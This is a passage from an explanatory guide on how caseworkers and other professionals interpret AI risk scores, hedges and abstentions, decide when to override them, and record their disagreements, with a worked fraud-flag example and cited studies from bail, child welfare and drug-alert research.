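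In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while some answers had only a statement of confidence and no explanation. People trusted answers with longer explanations more, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. These models are old, and newer ones write differently, but the finding is at least as much about the readers as the models.

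The experiment also simulated a remedy by selecting responses whose wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", happened to match the model's internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed, but participants' own answers did not become more accurate, because they didn't know enough about the subjects to replace an answer they doubted. A caseworker who can open the payslips is in a better position to use a warning that the model is unsure.

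Words are still a crude way to convey a probability. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases:

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
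| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People evidently notice extremes of expressed confidence. But "pretty confident" drew far more reliance than "pretty sure", though the two mean much the same in ordinary English, and "I would answer", which expresses hardly any confidence, drew as much as "fairly sure". If an agency doesn't control which phrases a model uses, the model's wording in effect determines how much staff rely on each answer.

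Hedging can still improve decisions. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 404 people that used eight yes-or-no medical questions and a fictitious search engine that was right on half of them. One group saw answers without hedges. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

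| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a difference that was clearly more than chance. In an exploratory analysis, the gain came from fewer people accepting wrong answers.

The hedges seem to have worked by making people look for answers elsewhere, even though the researchers had placed them at random, so a hedge was no sign that an answer was wrong. In the first-person group, participants did their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. They were about equally accurate on both, which suggests that the hedges made some of them more careful with the system in general. Participants also became less willing to use the system.

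The benefit of hedging depends on how often the system is wrong. When it is wrong half the time, almost any extra checking helps, and people with no AI did as well as those whose AI hedged. When it is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly lead people to check correct answers. A hedge should therefore prompt users to look at the evidence, but they should never treat the hedge itself as a sign that the answer is wrong.

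### Abstentions and silence

Some systems withhold advice on certain cases. The user has to know the rule for when they do, because "no recommendation" could mean that the wage record was missing, that the model's prediction was too uncertain, or that the agency doesn't allow the score for this kind of claim. An abstention is also different from the absence of a flag. An unflagged claim has a low score and a 1.2% chance of being fraudulent, while a claim on which the system abstained has no score, so the caseworker has to start from the base rate for such claims.

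When an AI sometimes withholds advice, this can change how people treat the advice it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. For about half of them, the AI was introduced as a system that advises when its input is likely to help, and it gave no advice on two of the eight decisions. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone received advice.

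Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 38.2% switched if the AI had always advised and 53.3% if it had sometimes abstained. Among the other 340, the share fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, though that difference could be due to chance. The confident participants also found the task less demanding when the AI sometimes abstained. The researchers suggest that people who trust their own judgement tire of weighing up one recommendation after another. In a smaller comparison, limited to decisions where the confident participants had first chosen poorly, they accepted advice less often over time when the AI always advised, but not when it sometimes abstained.

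The AI abstained at random and all its advice was good, so the abstentions did not make the remaining advice any better. Confident users still became more receptive to it, which did them no harm in this experiment. Wolczynski and colleagues did not test wrong advice, and an experienced caseworker who believes the AI gives advice only when it is reliable might accept more wrong advice too. She should ask for the error rate of the remaining advice before giving it extra weight.

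AI output most often comes with no information about its uncertainty. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models can't reliably indicate when their output is uncertain. If a summary says that a claimant has a second job, a reader can't infer from the absence of "probably" how certain the claim is. A plain flag doesn't show certainty either, because it looks the same at a score of 0.51 as at 0.99.

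### A training objective

A test of this competence has to cover both the arithmetic and the limits of what an output can show:

> The caseworker receives a calculator, a validation report for a score she has not used before, and 12 outputs that include scores, probabilities, ranges, prediction sets, hedged statements and abstentions. The report gives the base rate and the error rates in percentages. Within 45 minutes, she works out the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent, both at the reported base rate and at a lower one, and each answer is within two percentage points of the correct value. For each of the 12 outputs, she states how often outputs of that kind are right for that group of claimants, or says that the report does not show it. She gets at least ten right and never gives a figure that the report does not support.

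As before, the figures are invented. The report in the test should use percentages even if the agency's own reports use counts, because providers' documents often use them and converting them into counts of people is part of the skill. The trainer should avoid a 5% base rate, because someone could then pass by remembering "about 30%". The outputs should include at least one probability that is well calibrated overall but untested for the claimant's group, and at least one prediction set whose 90% coverage the caseworker might wrongly apply to the single claim. A caseworker who does the sums correctly but reads a score of 0.8 as an 80% probability should fail, since at work the agency can do the sums for her.

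## Deciding when to override

To decide what to do about a flagged claim, the caseworker has to weigh its 30% chance of being fraudulent against the harm each mistake would do. If she stops an honest person's payment, that person may miss the rent. If she pays a fraudulent claim, the agency loses money but may recover some of it later.

### The threshold

Let $C_1$ be the harm of acting on a wrong flag and $C_2$ the harm of failing to act on a correct one. If the flag is right with probability $p$, stopping the payment has an expected harm of $(1-p)C_1$ and paying has an expected harm of $pC_2$. Stopping is the better choice only if its expected harm is smaller, which means that

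$$p > \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

Suppose the agency considers wrongly stopping a payment four times as bad as missing a fraud. Then $C_1$ is 4, $C_2$ is 1 and the threshold is 80%. At a 30% chance of fraud, stopping the payment has an expected harm of about 2.8 and paying about 0.3, so the flag alone doesn't justify stopping it. Even among claims that score 0.9 or more, only 60% are fraudulent, so no score justifies stopping a payment by itself. The agency should therefore no longer treat its flags as recommendations to stop payments.

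A flag does justify an inquiry, and it is useful mainly for showing the caseworker where to spend her time. If she could find out for certain whether a flagged claim was fraudulent, she would avoid the expected harm of 0.3 from simply paying it. For an unflagged claim, which has a 1.2% chance of fraud, the same inquiry would avoid only about 0.01.

The threshold can be very different elsewhere. If a hospital considers a missed cancer 20 times as bad as recalling a healthy patient, the threshold for a recall is just under 5%, so a flag that means a 30% chance of cancer is more than enough to justify one.

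These harms affect claimants, patients and the public, but users may also think about the consequences for themselves. A caseworker who pays a flagged claim that turns out to be fraudulent may have to explain why she ignored the flag, but nobody may ever ask her about an honest claimant whose payment she stopped. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, a result consistent with recommendations changing the personal consequences judges expect from a decision. The agency should therefore set the ratio of harms itself, in writing. Otherwise, two caseworkers who agree about the facts may treat the same claimant differently.

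### Updating on what the file contains

What the caseworker finds in the file changes the probability of fraud, which is easiest to calculate with odds. Among flagged claims, 40 are fraudulent for every 95 that are honest, so the odds of fraud start at 40 to 95. If she finds something ten times more likely in an honest claim than in a fraudulent one, she multiplies the 95 by ten, and if it is ten times more likely in a fraudulent claim, she multiplies the 40 by ten instead.

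| What she finds | Strength of the evidence | Odds of fraud | Probability of fraud | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | 40 to 95 | 30% | Inquire |
| The employer confirms that it reported the wages twice | Ten times likelier if honest | 40 to 950 | 4% | Pay |
| Payslips from an employer that the claimant never declared | Ten times likelier if fraudulent | 400 to 95 | 81% | Stop the payment |

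The factor of ten is invented, but the agency could estimate such factors from closed cases. For example, if 50% of fraudulent flagged claims and 5% of honest flagged claims involved an undeclared employer, the factor would be ten.

The decision to stop the payment is much less secure than the decision to pay. If the undeclared payslips were only nine times as likely with fraud as without it, the probability of fraud would be 79% and she shouldn't stop the payment. Another check is therefore worth making first, such as asking the claimant about the second job. Once the employer has confirmed the doubled wages, she can pay without checking further, because even a strong sign of fraud would only raise the probability back to 30%.

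A good decision can still turn out badly. If the caseworker stops payments at 81%, about one in five of the people affected will be honest. The agency accepted that error rate when it set the threshold, so one such case doesn't show that she decided wrongly.

This method works only for evidence that the flag doesn't already reflect. Suppose the score flagged a claim because the wage record shows 2,400 and the claimant declared 1,200. The caseworker opens the wage record, sees 2,400 and takes it as confirmation. If she multiplies the odds by ten, she goes from 30% to 81% without having learned anything new. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake, called correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's recommendation as independent of their own information even when both draw on the same evidence. In the model, this can leave people worse off than they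 would be without the AI's information.

An override therefore adds value when it rests on information that the system lacked or processed wrongly. The score did not include the employer's explanation, and it counted the doubled wages as real income. If a caseworker has only the same inputs as the score, and they are all correct, the caseworker would have to weigh them better to improve on it, and the research on overrides suggests that few people can.

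### What overrides achieve in practice

Some of the strongest evidence against overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, rejecting 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

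A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees about who is risky, or because she tolerates more or less risk than its designers. To isolate the first reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate the algorithm's results. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, they could plot the judges' release rates against misconduct among the people released, and extend the line to a release rate of 100%. Repeating this for defendants below each risk score gave them estimates for the algorithm at different release rates.

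On this measure, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Of all the judges, 69% did worse than if they had picked the same number of people at random, though this figure has a wide margin of error. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90% figure when they published the study in a journal in 2025.

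The better judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence. Both groups overrode the algorithm about as often and used its inputs in much the same way, and the better judges were not measurably more experienced.

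None of these judges had much chance to learn more about a defendant. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode correct advice more than twice as many times as wrong advice. Because there was three times as much correct advice to override, this does not mean they did worse than guessing.

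| | Correct advice | Wrong advice | All advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all decisions | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| Overrides, as a share of all decisions | 20.8% | 9.7% | 30.5% |
| Overrides, as a share of that kind of advice | 28% | 39% | 30.5% |

The participants had some ability to detect wrong advice, since about 32% of their overrides were right, compared with 25% if they had overridden at random. But if rejecting right advice is as bad as accepting wrong advice, people should override only when they are more likely than not to be right. Participants got between 61.8% and 66.9% of decisions right, depending on how the experiment presented the advice, whereas they would have got 75% right by accepting all of it.

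To see how selective users have to be, let $a$ be the share of advice that is right, $h$ the share of wrong advice that they override and $f$ the share of correct advice that they override. Their overrides correct $(1-a)h$ of all decisions and spoil $af$. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps only if

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

When an AI is right 75% of the time, users who override it will be more accurate than the AI alone only if they are more than three times as likely to override wrong advice as correct advice. The participants were only 1.4 times as likely. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, users would have to be more than 19 times as likely, so they need to become more selective as the AI becomes more accurate.

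Whether to override a fraud flag depends on how often the flags are right and how bad each kind of mistake is, not on the score's overall accuracy. The score is right about 895 of the 1,000 claims, but most of those are honest claims that it didn't flag. Only 30% of its flags are right, and a wrongful stop is four times as bad as a missed fraud. If the caseworker paid all 135 flagged claims, she would miss 40 frauds, while stopping them all would wrongly stop 95 payments, which is as bad as missing 380 frauds.

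The participants saw the same photographs and specifications as the AI, so they had little information to add. Some also saw whether the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed. When the two agreed, these participants overrode 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% among those who couldn't see the separate assessments. Both assessments came from the same model, and their agreement didn't indicate that the advice was right.

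Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better when their risk-scoring tool went wrong. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined a period when a software fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, such as zeros where a family had a history. The researchers recalculated the scores and checked how workers had responded to the wrong ones.

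Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports they investigated, compared with 15% of the others investigated. The workers had evidently noticed something that the displayed score did not reflect.

Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. The tool labelled some reports as mandatory investigations, which workers could decline only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake, a modest difference. Below the highest scores, there was no clear sign that they corrected overestimates.

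The workers could listen to the call and look up the correct family history in the county's records. They had also learned the job before the score existed. The researchers believe these conditions helped, but they couldn't test each one separately in a retrospective study. New workers who have always had a score might not do as well.

### Does discretion help or harm?

Other evidence besides the bail study supports the view that discretion mostly adds error. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a model that researchers trained to predict what judges would decide. The model's decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges' own, which suggests that judges apply their own standards inconsistently. The review also cites an estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct. Angelova and colleagues mention similar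 results outside the courts, including a study in which hiring managers who more often overrode a system made worse hires.

The other side argues that a system's average accuracy is a poor guide to failures like the one in Allegheny County. A provider can measure accuracy on correct data without knowing that the live system is receiving zeros. If the county had made the score binding, nobody could have corrected it.

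A tool can also give poor recommendations when its software is working properly. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in about half of 1,891 bail cases and departed from it in 24.5% of the cases where it was shown. Following the tool every time would have produced more errors than the judge made about who would miss court or commit a violent offence, particularly by imposing cash bail on more people who didn't need it. Seeing the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

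The two bail studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues compared how well judges and the tool ranked defendants by risk, with the share of releases held constant. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, which also depend on its cut-off. In cases where the judge saw no recommendation, the judge imposed cash bail 25.2% of the time and the tool would have recommended it 36.5% of the time. A tool can rank people well and still have its cut-off in the wrong place, as our fraud score does. The Dane County trial also involved only one judge (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*), who may have been unusually good.

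Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children reported to a US child protection agency. Teams of social workers decided which families to investigate, and for a random selection of families they could also consult a risk score, which they were free to ignore. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. The teams didn't investigate more families overall, or more high-scoring families. Their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to information it didn't contain, such as who had custody and what had recently changed.

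This trial is strong evidence that a score can help people who keep their discretion, but weaker evidence that they do better than the score alone. No group in the trial let the algorithm decide, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened if it had. One plausible reason for the teams' success is that the score predicted whether a child would enter foster care, while the teams also considered whether an investigation would help.

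College advisers seem to use their own information in a similar way. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, estimate that two in three interventions by advisers at Georgia State University plausibly drew on context that an algorithm lacked, such as a student's money troubles. They caution that their data can't prove that the advisers chose well.

Discretion probably adds error when a system works as well as its tests suggest, its cut-off reflects the harms of its errors, and users know little beyond its inputs. The used-car experiment came close to these conditions. Discretion is more likely to help when users know relevant facts that the system doesn't, when its inputs may be wrong, or when it predicts something other than what the decision is about. A caseworker who can check payslips and make phone calls is well placed to help if she does so. If she relies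 on her impression of the claimant instead, she will probably do no better than the weaker judges.

### Between accepting and overriding

When the caseworker sees a flag, she can look for more data, defer the decision or escalate it instead of immediately choosing between stopping and paying.

| Option | When it makes sense | On a flagged claim | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek data | She can get a fact that might change the decision | Phones the employer about the doubled wages | She collects documents that only repeat the score's inputs |
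| Defer | The fact will take time to arrive and waiting does little harm | Keeps paying until the next payslip arrives | The agency suspends the payment while she waits |
| Escalate | The evidence conflicts, or she lacks the authority or expertise | Passes a self-employed person's accounts to a specialist | The specialist hears her opinion first and simply agrees |

The agency has to be careful when it defers a decision. If it suspends payments during an inquiry, the claimant loses the money while the probability of fraud is still 30%, a loss the threshold should prevent.

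How much escalation helps depends on how good the second person is. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a procedure for yes-or-no decisions in which a person and an AI decide independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If each person is right with probability $p_H$, the AI is right with probability $p_{AI}$ and their errors are independent, the procedure gives the right answer with probability

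$$p_H p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})p_H + (1-p_H)p_{AI}p_H$$

The procedure gives the right answer when the first person and the AI are both right, or when they disagree and the second person resolves the disagreement correctly. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 75%, the procedure is right 80.5% of the time, which is better than either alone. If people are right 60% of the time and the AI 90%, the procedure is right only 79% of the time, and the agency would do better to follow the AI.

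Real gains are likely to be smaller, because the errors won't be fully independent. In the first example, the agency would also have to send 40% of its cases to a second person. Escalating only cases near the threshold, such as the claim at 81%, may be more practical.

### A training objective

To test this competence, the trainer has to give the caseworker the threshold and see whether she applies it to the evidence:

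> The caseworker receives 20 flagged claims she has not seen before, the agency's 80% threshold, a sheet showing how much weight to give common kinds of evidence, and her usual amount of time. Some files contain strong new evidence of fraud or honesty, some contain only the facts used in the score, and some lack a document she could request. For each claim, she chooses to pay, stop the payment, seek or wait for a specific piece of evidence, or escalate, and names the fact that justifies her choice. At least 17 of her choices match those of an expert panel, and she never stops a payment based only on the flag and the facts used in the score.

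The figures are again invented, except for the threshold, which follows from our assumed ratio of harms. The panel should agree on its answers before the test, using the same files and threshold. The trainer should mark the caseworker against those answers and ignore what investigators later found, since stopping a payment at 81% is the right decision even if the claimant turns out to be honest. At least four of the claims should justify stopping the payment, so that nobody can pass by asking for more documents every time.

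## Recording the disagreement

When the caseworker pays the claim with the doubled wages, she overrides the software, because it still presents every flag as a recommendation to stop the payment. She should write an *override record*, an account of what the AI recommended, what she decided and why. The details it needs depend on who will use it.

The person affected needs the decision, the reason and the evidence in plain words so that they can understand the decision and contest it. A supervisor reviewing the caseworker's judgement also needs to know what she thought before she saw the flag and what she checked, because the decision alone doesn't show whether she reasoned well or got lucky. An engineer repairing the score needs the version, the exact inputs and the output to reproduce the error, but hardly needs to know what the caseworker thought.

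These uses can conflict. A caseworker who expects her supervisor to mark her down for overriding the system will write as little as possible, and the engineers then lose one of the best sources of information about faults. The agency can reduce this problem by giving the engineers the records without names.

### A full record and a poor one

The two records below describe the same invented decision.

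| Field | Full record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Fraud score 3.2, which flags claims at 0.5 or more | Fraud score |
| Inputs | Declared income for August: 1,200. Wage record for August: two entries of 1,200, total 2,400 | – |
| Recommendation and stated uncertainty | Flagged: stop payment and refer to investigators. Note on screen: about 30 in 100 flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent | Flagged |
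| User's own view, and when she formed it | Pay. Entered at 10:05 from the declaration and payslip, before the flag appeared at 10:06 | – |
| Evidence relied on | August payslip for 1,200 (document 4). Call to the employer's payroll office at 10:20, which confirmed that it had reported August twice | Checked file |
| Decision | Pay in full, 14 September 2026, 10:30 | Paid |
| Reason | Wrong input. The score used an income of 2,400, but the claimant earned and declared 1,200. Nothing else in the file suggests fraud | Other |
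| Who was told | The employer, to correct its report. The person responsible for the score, because other claims may have the same fault | – |

The poor record is accurate, and the decision in it is right. But a caseworker who paid the claim without opening the file could have written it, and an engineer who read it would not learn about the duplicate wages.

The recorded inputs have to be a copy of what the score used at the time. Once the employer corrects its report, the wage record will show 1,200, and anyone who looks up the claim will wonder why the score flagged it.

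The caseworker's own view is most informative if she enters it before she sees the flag, for the same reason that researchers ask participants for a decision before showing them advice. The software therefore has to hide the flag until then. If she gets only flagged claims, she knows from the start that each one is flagged, and the record should show that she formed her view after knowing this.

The inputs to a language model's summary are the user's question and the documents the model received. An agent's inputs also include its instructions, and the record should point to the log of the agent's actions.

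### What physicians do with override reasons

Hospitals have the longest experience with such records. Prescribing software warns physicians about problems such as drug interactions and allergies, and a physician who prescribes the drug anyway often has to give a reason. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than AI that learned from data, but the user's task is much the same.

A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that physicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. In 2020, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, by Poly, Islam and colleagues, reviewed 23 studies and found a similar range of average override rates, 46% to 96%. A high override rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Of our 135 flags, 95 are wrong, so if our caseworkers decided every flagged claim correctly, they would override 70% of the flags.

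The share of overrides that were justified is harder to determine. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues examined, reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The share depended heavily on the type of alert, as the US evidence review *Making Healthcare Safer IV* also concluded. In one study by Nanji and colleagues, reviewers approved of 92% of overrides of allergy alerts but only 12% of overrides of interaction alerts.

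The reviewers' criteria probably matter just as much. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), including Nanji, judged that 68% of interaction alert overrides from the same three years were appropriate. They reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, first asking mainly whether the drug combination was too dangerous. They then checked the patients' records to see whether the prescribers had done what their reasons implied, such as ordering a blood test. Only 214 overrides (43%) passed both checks.

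Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review examined harm to patients. All five reported more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

The reasons users record for overriding an alert often reveal little. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers 3.1 million interaction alerts from ten US sites, where users overrode 91% of them. The sites' menus offered between 3 and 100 reasons. Seven sites included reasons that had nothing to do with interactions, such as that the patient was not pregnant, and users chose these almost 85,000 times. Wright and colleagues suspect that many users pick the top item or a random one to get on with prescribing.

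"Will monitor as recommended", the first reason on the list, was also the most common in Slight and colleagues' sample, at 44%. Physicians may have intended to monitor, but the reviewers found that the monitoring had taken place in only 43 of the 121 otherwise appropriate overrides with this reason. A physician's stated plan is therefore weak evidence that the action will follow, unless the software also creates the task. Wright and colleagues recommend letting physicians order the test directly from the alert.

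Another 20% of the reasons were "other", which was supposed to come with an explanation. Physicians usually left the explanation blank, but reviewers found a possible reason in the patient's notes in 70 of the 80 blank cases. The physicians may well have had a reason and not entered it.

In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) found even less informative reasons at two Saudi hospitals, where physicians overrode 4.2 million alerts in two and a half years. The most common reason, at 43%, was "physician approved override", which only restates the override. In another 38%, physicians chose the menu option for giving no reason.

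This is unsurprising, because the box appears repeatedly, usually for an alert the physician considers irrelevant, and any entry closes it.

### Codes or free text

Coded reasons in a menu are quick to select and easy to count, but users can choose only the reasons that the menu's designers thought of. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about blood pressure treatment whose menu offered plans such as repeating the measurement or reviewing the chart, but had no option for disagreeing with the recommendation. Some physicians used the comment field to disagree or to explain that the patient could not tolerate the drug.

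Comments can also reveal faults in the software. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) examined 120 alert rules at a Boston hospital group, each with at least ten comments. The researchers read up to 50 comments per rule and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic. Sixty-two rules were broken, and another 13 ignored important information in the record. One rule was meant to warn about low or missing potassium results in patients taking the heart drug digoxin. It also fired whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" in place of a number, even if the patient had a recent normal result. After the hospital group repaired the rule, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

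Rules that attracted comments more often were no more likely to be faulty than the others, so counting comments didn't help to find the broken ones. Searching the comments for words and punctuation that suggested annoyance worked better. Of the 20 rules this search ranked highest, 16 had a fault, compared with about 12 in a random selection. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so the hospital group decided its staff could read all of them every day.

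Free text has its own problems. At the Saudi hospitals, physicians typed something in fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and about two thirds of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". Wright and colleagues didn't collect free text because their earlier work had often found private patient information in it, and sometimes passwords. Sincere comments can also be unclear. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) note in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* that pharmacists often find prescribers' override reasons ambiguous.

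The benefits agency should combine a short menu of reason codes with one sentence of free text. Four codes would cover most overrides of the fraud score: wrong input, use outside the score's intended purpose, new evidence in the file, and a flag too weak on its own. The sentence should name the document or fact that decided the case. To check whether staff read the menu, the agency could shuffle its order for a week. If they still mostly choose whichever code is listed first, the codes don't reliably show why they overrode the score.

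### What the records can't show

Suppose caseworkers stop the payment on 20 of the 135 flagged claims and pay the other 115. Investigators examine the 20 and find fraud in 16. Nobody examines the 115, so the agency learns how often its caseworkers were right to follow the flag, but not how often they were right to override it. The flagged claims contain 40 frauds, so 24 of the 115 paid claims must be fraudulent, but the agency can't learn this from the override records, however carefully the caseworkers fill them in.

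The agency can reduce this gap by investigating a random sample of the claims it paid. If it finds six frauds among 30, the share among all paid claims could plausibly be from 8% to 39%, so it needs a larger sample for a precise answer. In other fields the gap is permanent. If a physician withholds a drug because of an alert, nobody will know whether the drug would have harmed that patient.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using cases with known answers, but they reach different conclusions about who is usually right. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, the radiologists were right on 76 of the 86 occasions when most of them disagreed with the AI, although counting only majority disagreements favours the radiologists. In Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* found that the AI was right more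 often, in 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior radiologists. An agency therefore can't infer from a disagreement alone who was right.

Reviewers can judge whether a decision was reasonable given what the user could have known. For a sample of decisions, two reviewers read each file as it stood when the decision was made, without knowing the outcome or each other's opinion, and a third settles their disagreements. The agency should check how often the first two agree, because their verdicts mean little if they rarely do. Slight and colleagues had a second reviewer repeat 80 of their chart reviews and found a kappa of 0.84, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

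The choice of sample also matters. Alsaidan and colleagues judged 307 overrides and found 79% appropriate, but only 43% of those for alerts about newly recorded allergies. Warnings about duplicate drugs made up 80% of all alerts but only 37 of the 307 sampled overrides, so the 79% doesn't describe the hospitals' overrides as a whole. The benefits agency should also sample accepted flags, because a review of overrides alone would miss the honest claimants whose payments its caseworkers wrongly stopped.

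### When many records give the same reason

A single override for a wrong input may be due to chance. If caseworkers record duplicate wages as the reason for nine overrides in a month, and seven of them involve the same payroll company, that company's data are probably faulty. The agency should then review all claims that used those data, starting with any on which a caseworker followed the flag.

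*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a similar pattern in a hospital. The software warned about two anticoagulants whenever physicians prescribed them within 14 days of each other, even if the patient was never due to take both at once. Physicians and pharmacists overrode more than 90% of these alerts because the interaction didn't apply, so telling physicians to take the alerts more seriously would have been the wrong remedy. The researchers concluded that the software needed a separate time window for each interaction.

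A cluster of override records can also come from the users' own habits. If one team writes in nine records that the claimant seemed honest, the agency should look at how that team decides. The only way to tell a faulty system from a bad habit is to check the files. Some faults never produce a cluster because nobody notices them. If the score fails to flag a fraud and the caseworker pays the claim, there is no override to record.

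A cluster of recorded disagreements could have legal consequences under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires deployers to suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think it may present a risk even when used as instructed. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. An agency that collects reasons for disagreement but never reads them could find it hard to explain why it didn't act.

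### Reasons for agreeing

If caseworkers have to justify only their overrides, following a flag becomes easier than overriding it. Some hospitals may want this effect, since one purpose Wright and colleagues list for override reasons is to influence prescribers by forcing them to justify themselves. This makes sense if the alerts are nearly always right. But if a fraud score's flags are wrong 70% of the time, requiring reasons only for overrides pushes caseworkers towards stopping honest people's payments.

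If caseworkers give reasons only when they disagree with a flag, the agency also has no reasons on file for the claimants who most need them. A claimant whose payment stops needs an explanation, but the caseworker agreed with the flag in that case, so she would have written nothing. The reasons she does record are for claimants who get paid, and they rarely need an explanation.

Recording disagreement adds little work in our example. If the software fills in the version, inputs, recommendation and times, a caseworker might need two minutes to complete each record. Recording the 115 overrides would then take nearly four hours, and the 20 stopped payments another 40 minutes. Recording the 865 unflagged claims would take almost 29 hours, so for those the agency can rely on automatic logs and a reviewed sample, and ask for a reason only when a caseworker stops a payment.

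The alert studies did not test whether requiring reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing reduces over-reliance. Caseworkers could learn to type "agree with flag" 20 times, just as physicians typed "CCCC". The agency can make this harder by requiring every reason for stopping a payment to name a fact other than the flag. For minor decisions, such as whether to accept a spelling correction in a letter, writing a reason would waste time either way.

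### Liability

Fear of blame may also push users towards agreement. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 lay people acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers varied what they told participants about the AI. The table gives the share who sided with the patient. The last figure comes from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page by AZmed, which sells radiology software.

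| What the participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | 73% |
| The AI found it, and half of its alarms are false | 49% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but participants judged it much more harshly when the AI had been right. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to follow an AI's alarm even when she thinks it is false. The experiment doesn't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and harmed a patient with unnecessary treatment. A real jury may also reach different verdicts than participants who read short written cases.

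Error rates are a reason to record the stated uncertainty. If a caseworker pays a flagged claim that turns out to be fraudulent, a record without the 30% figure shows only that she ignored a warning, not that most such warnings are false.

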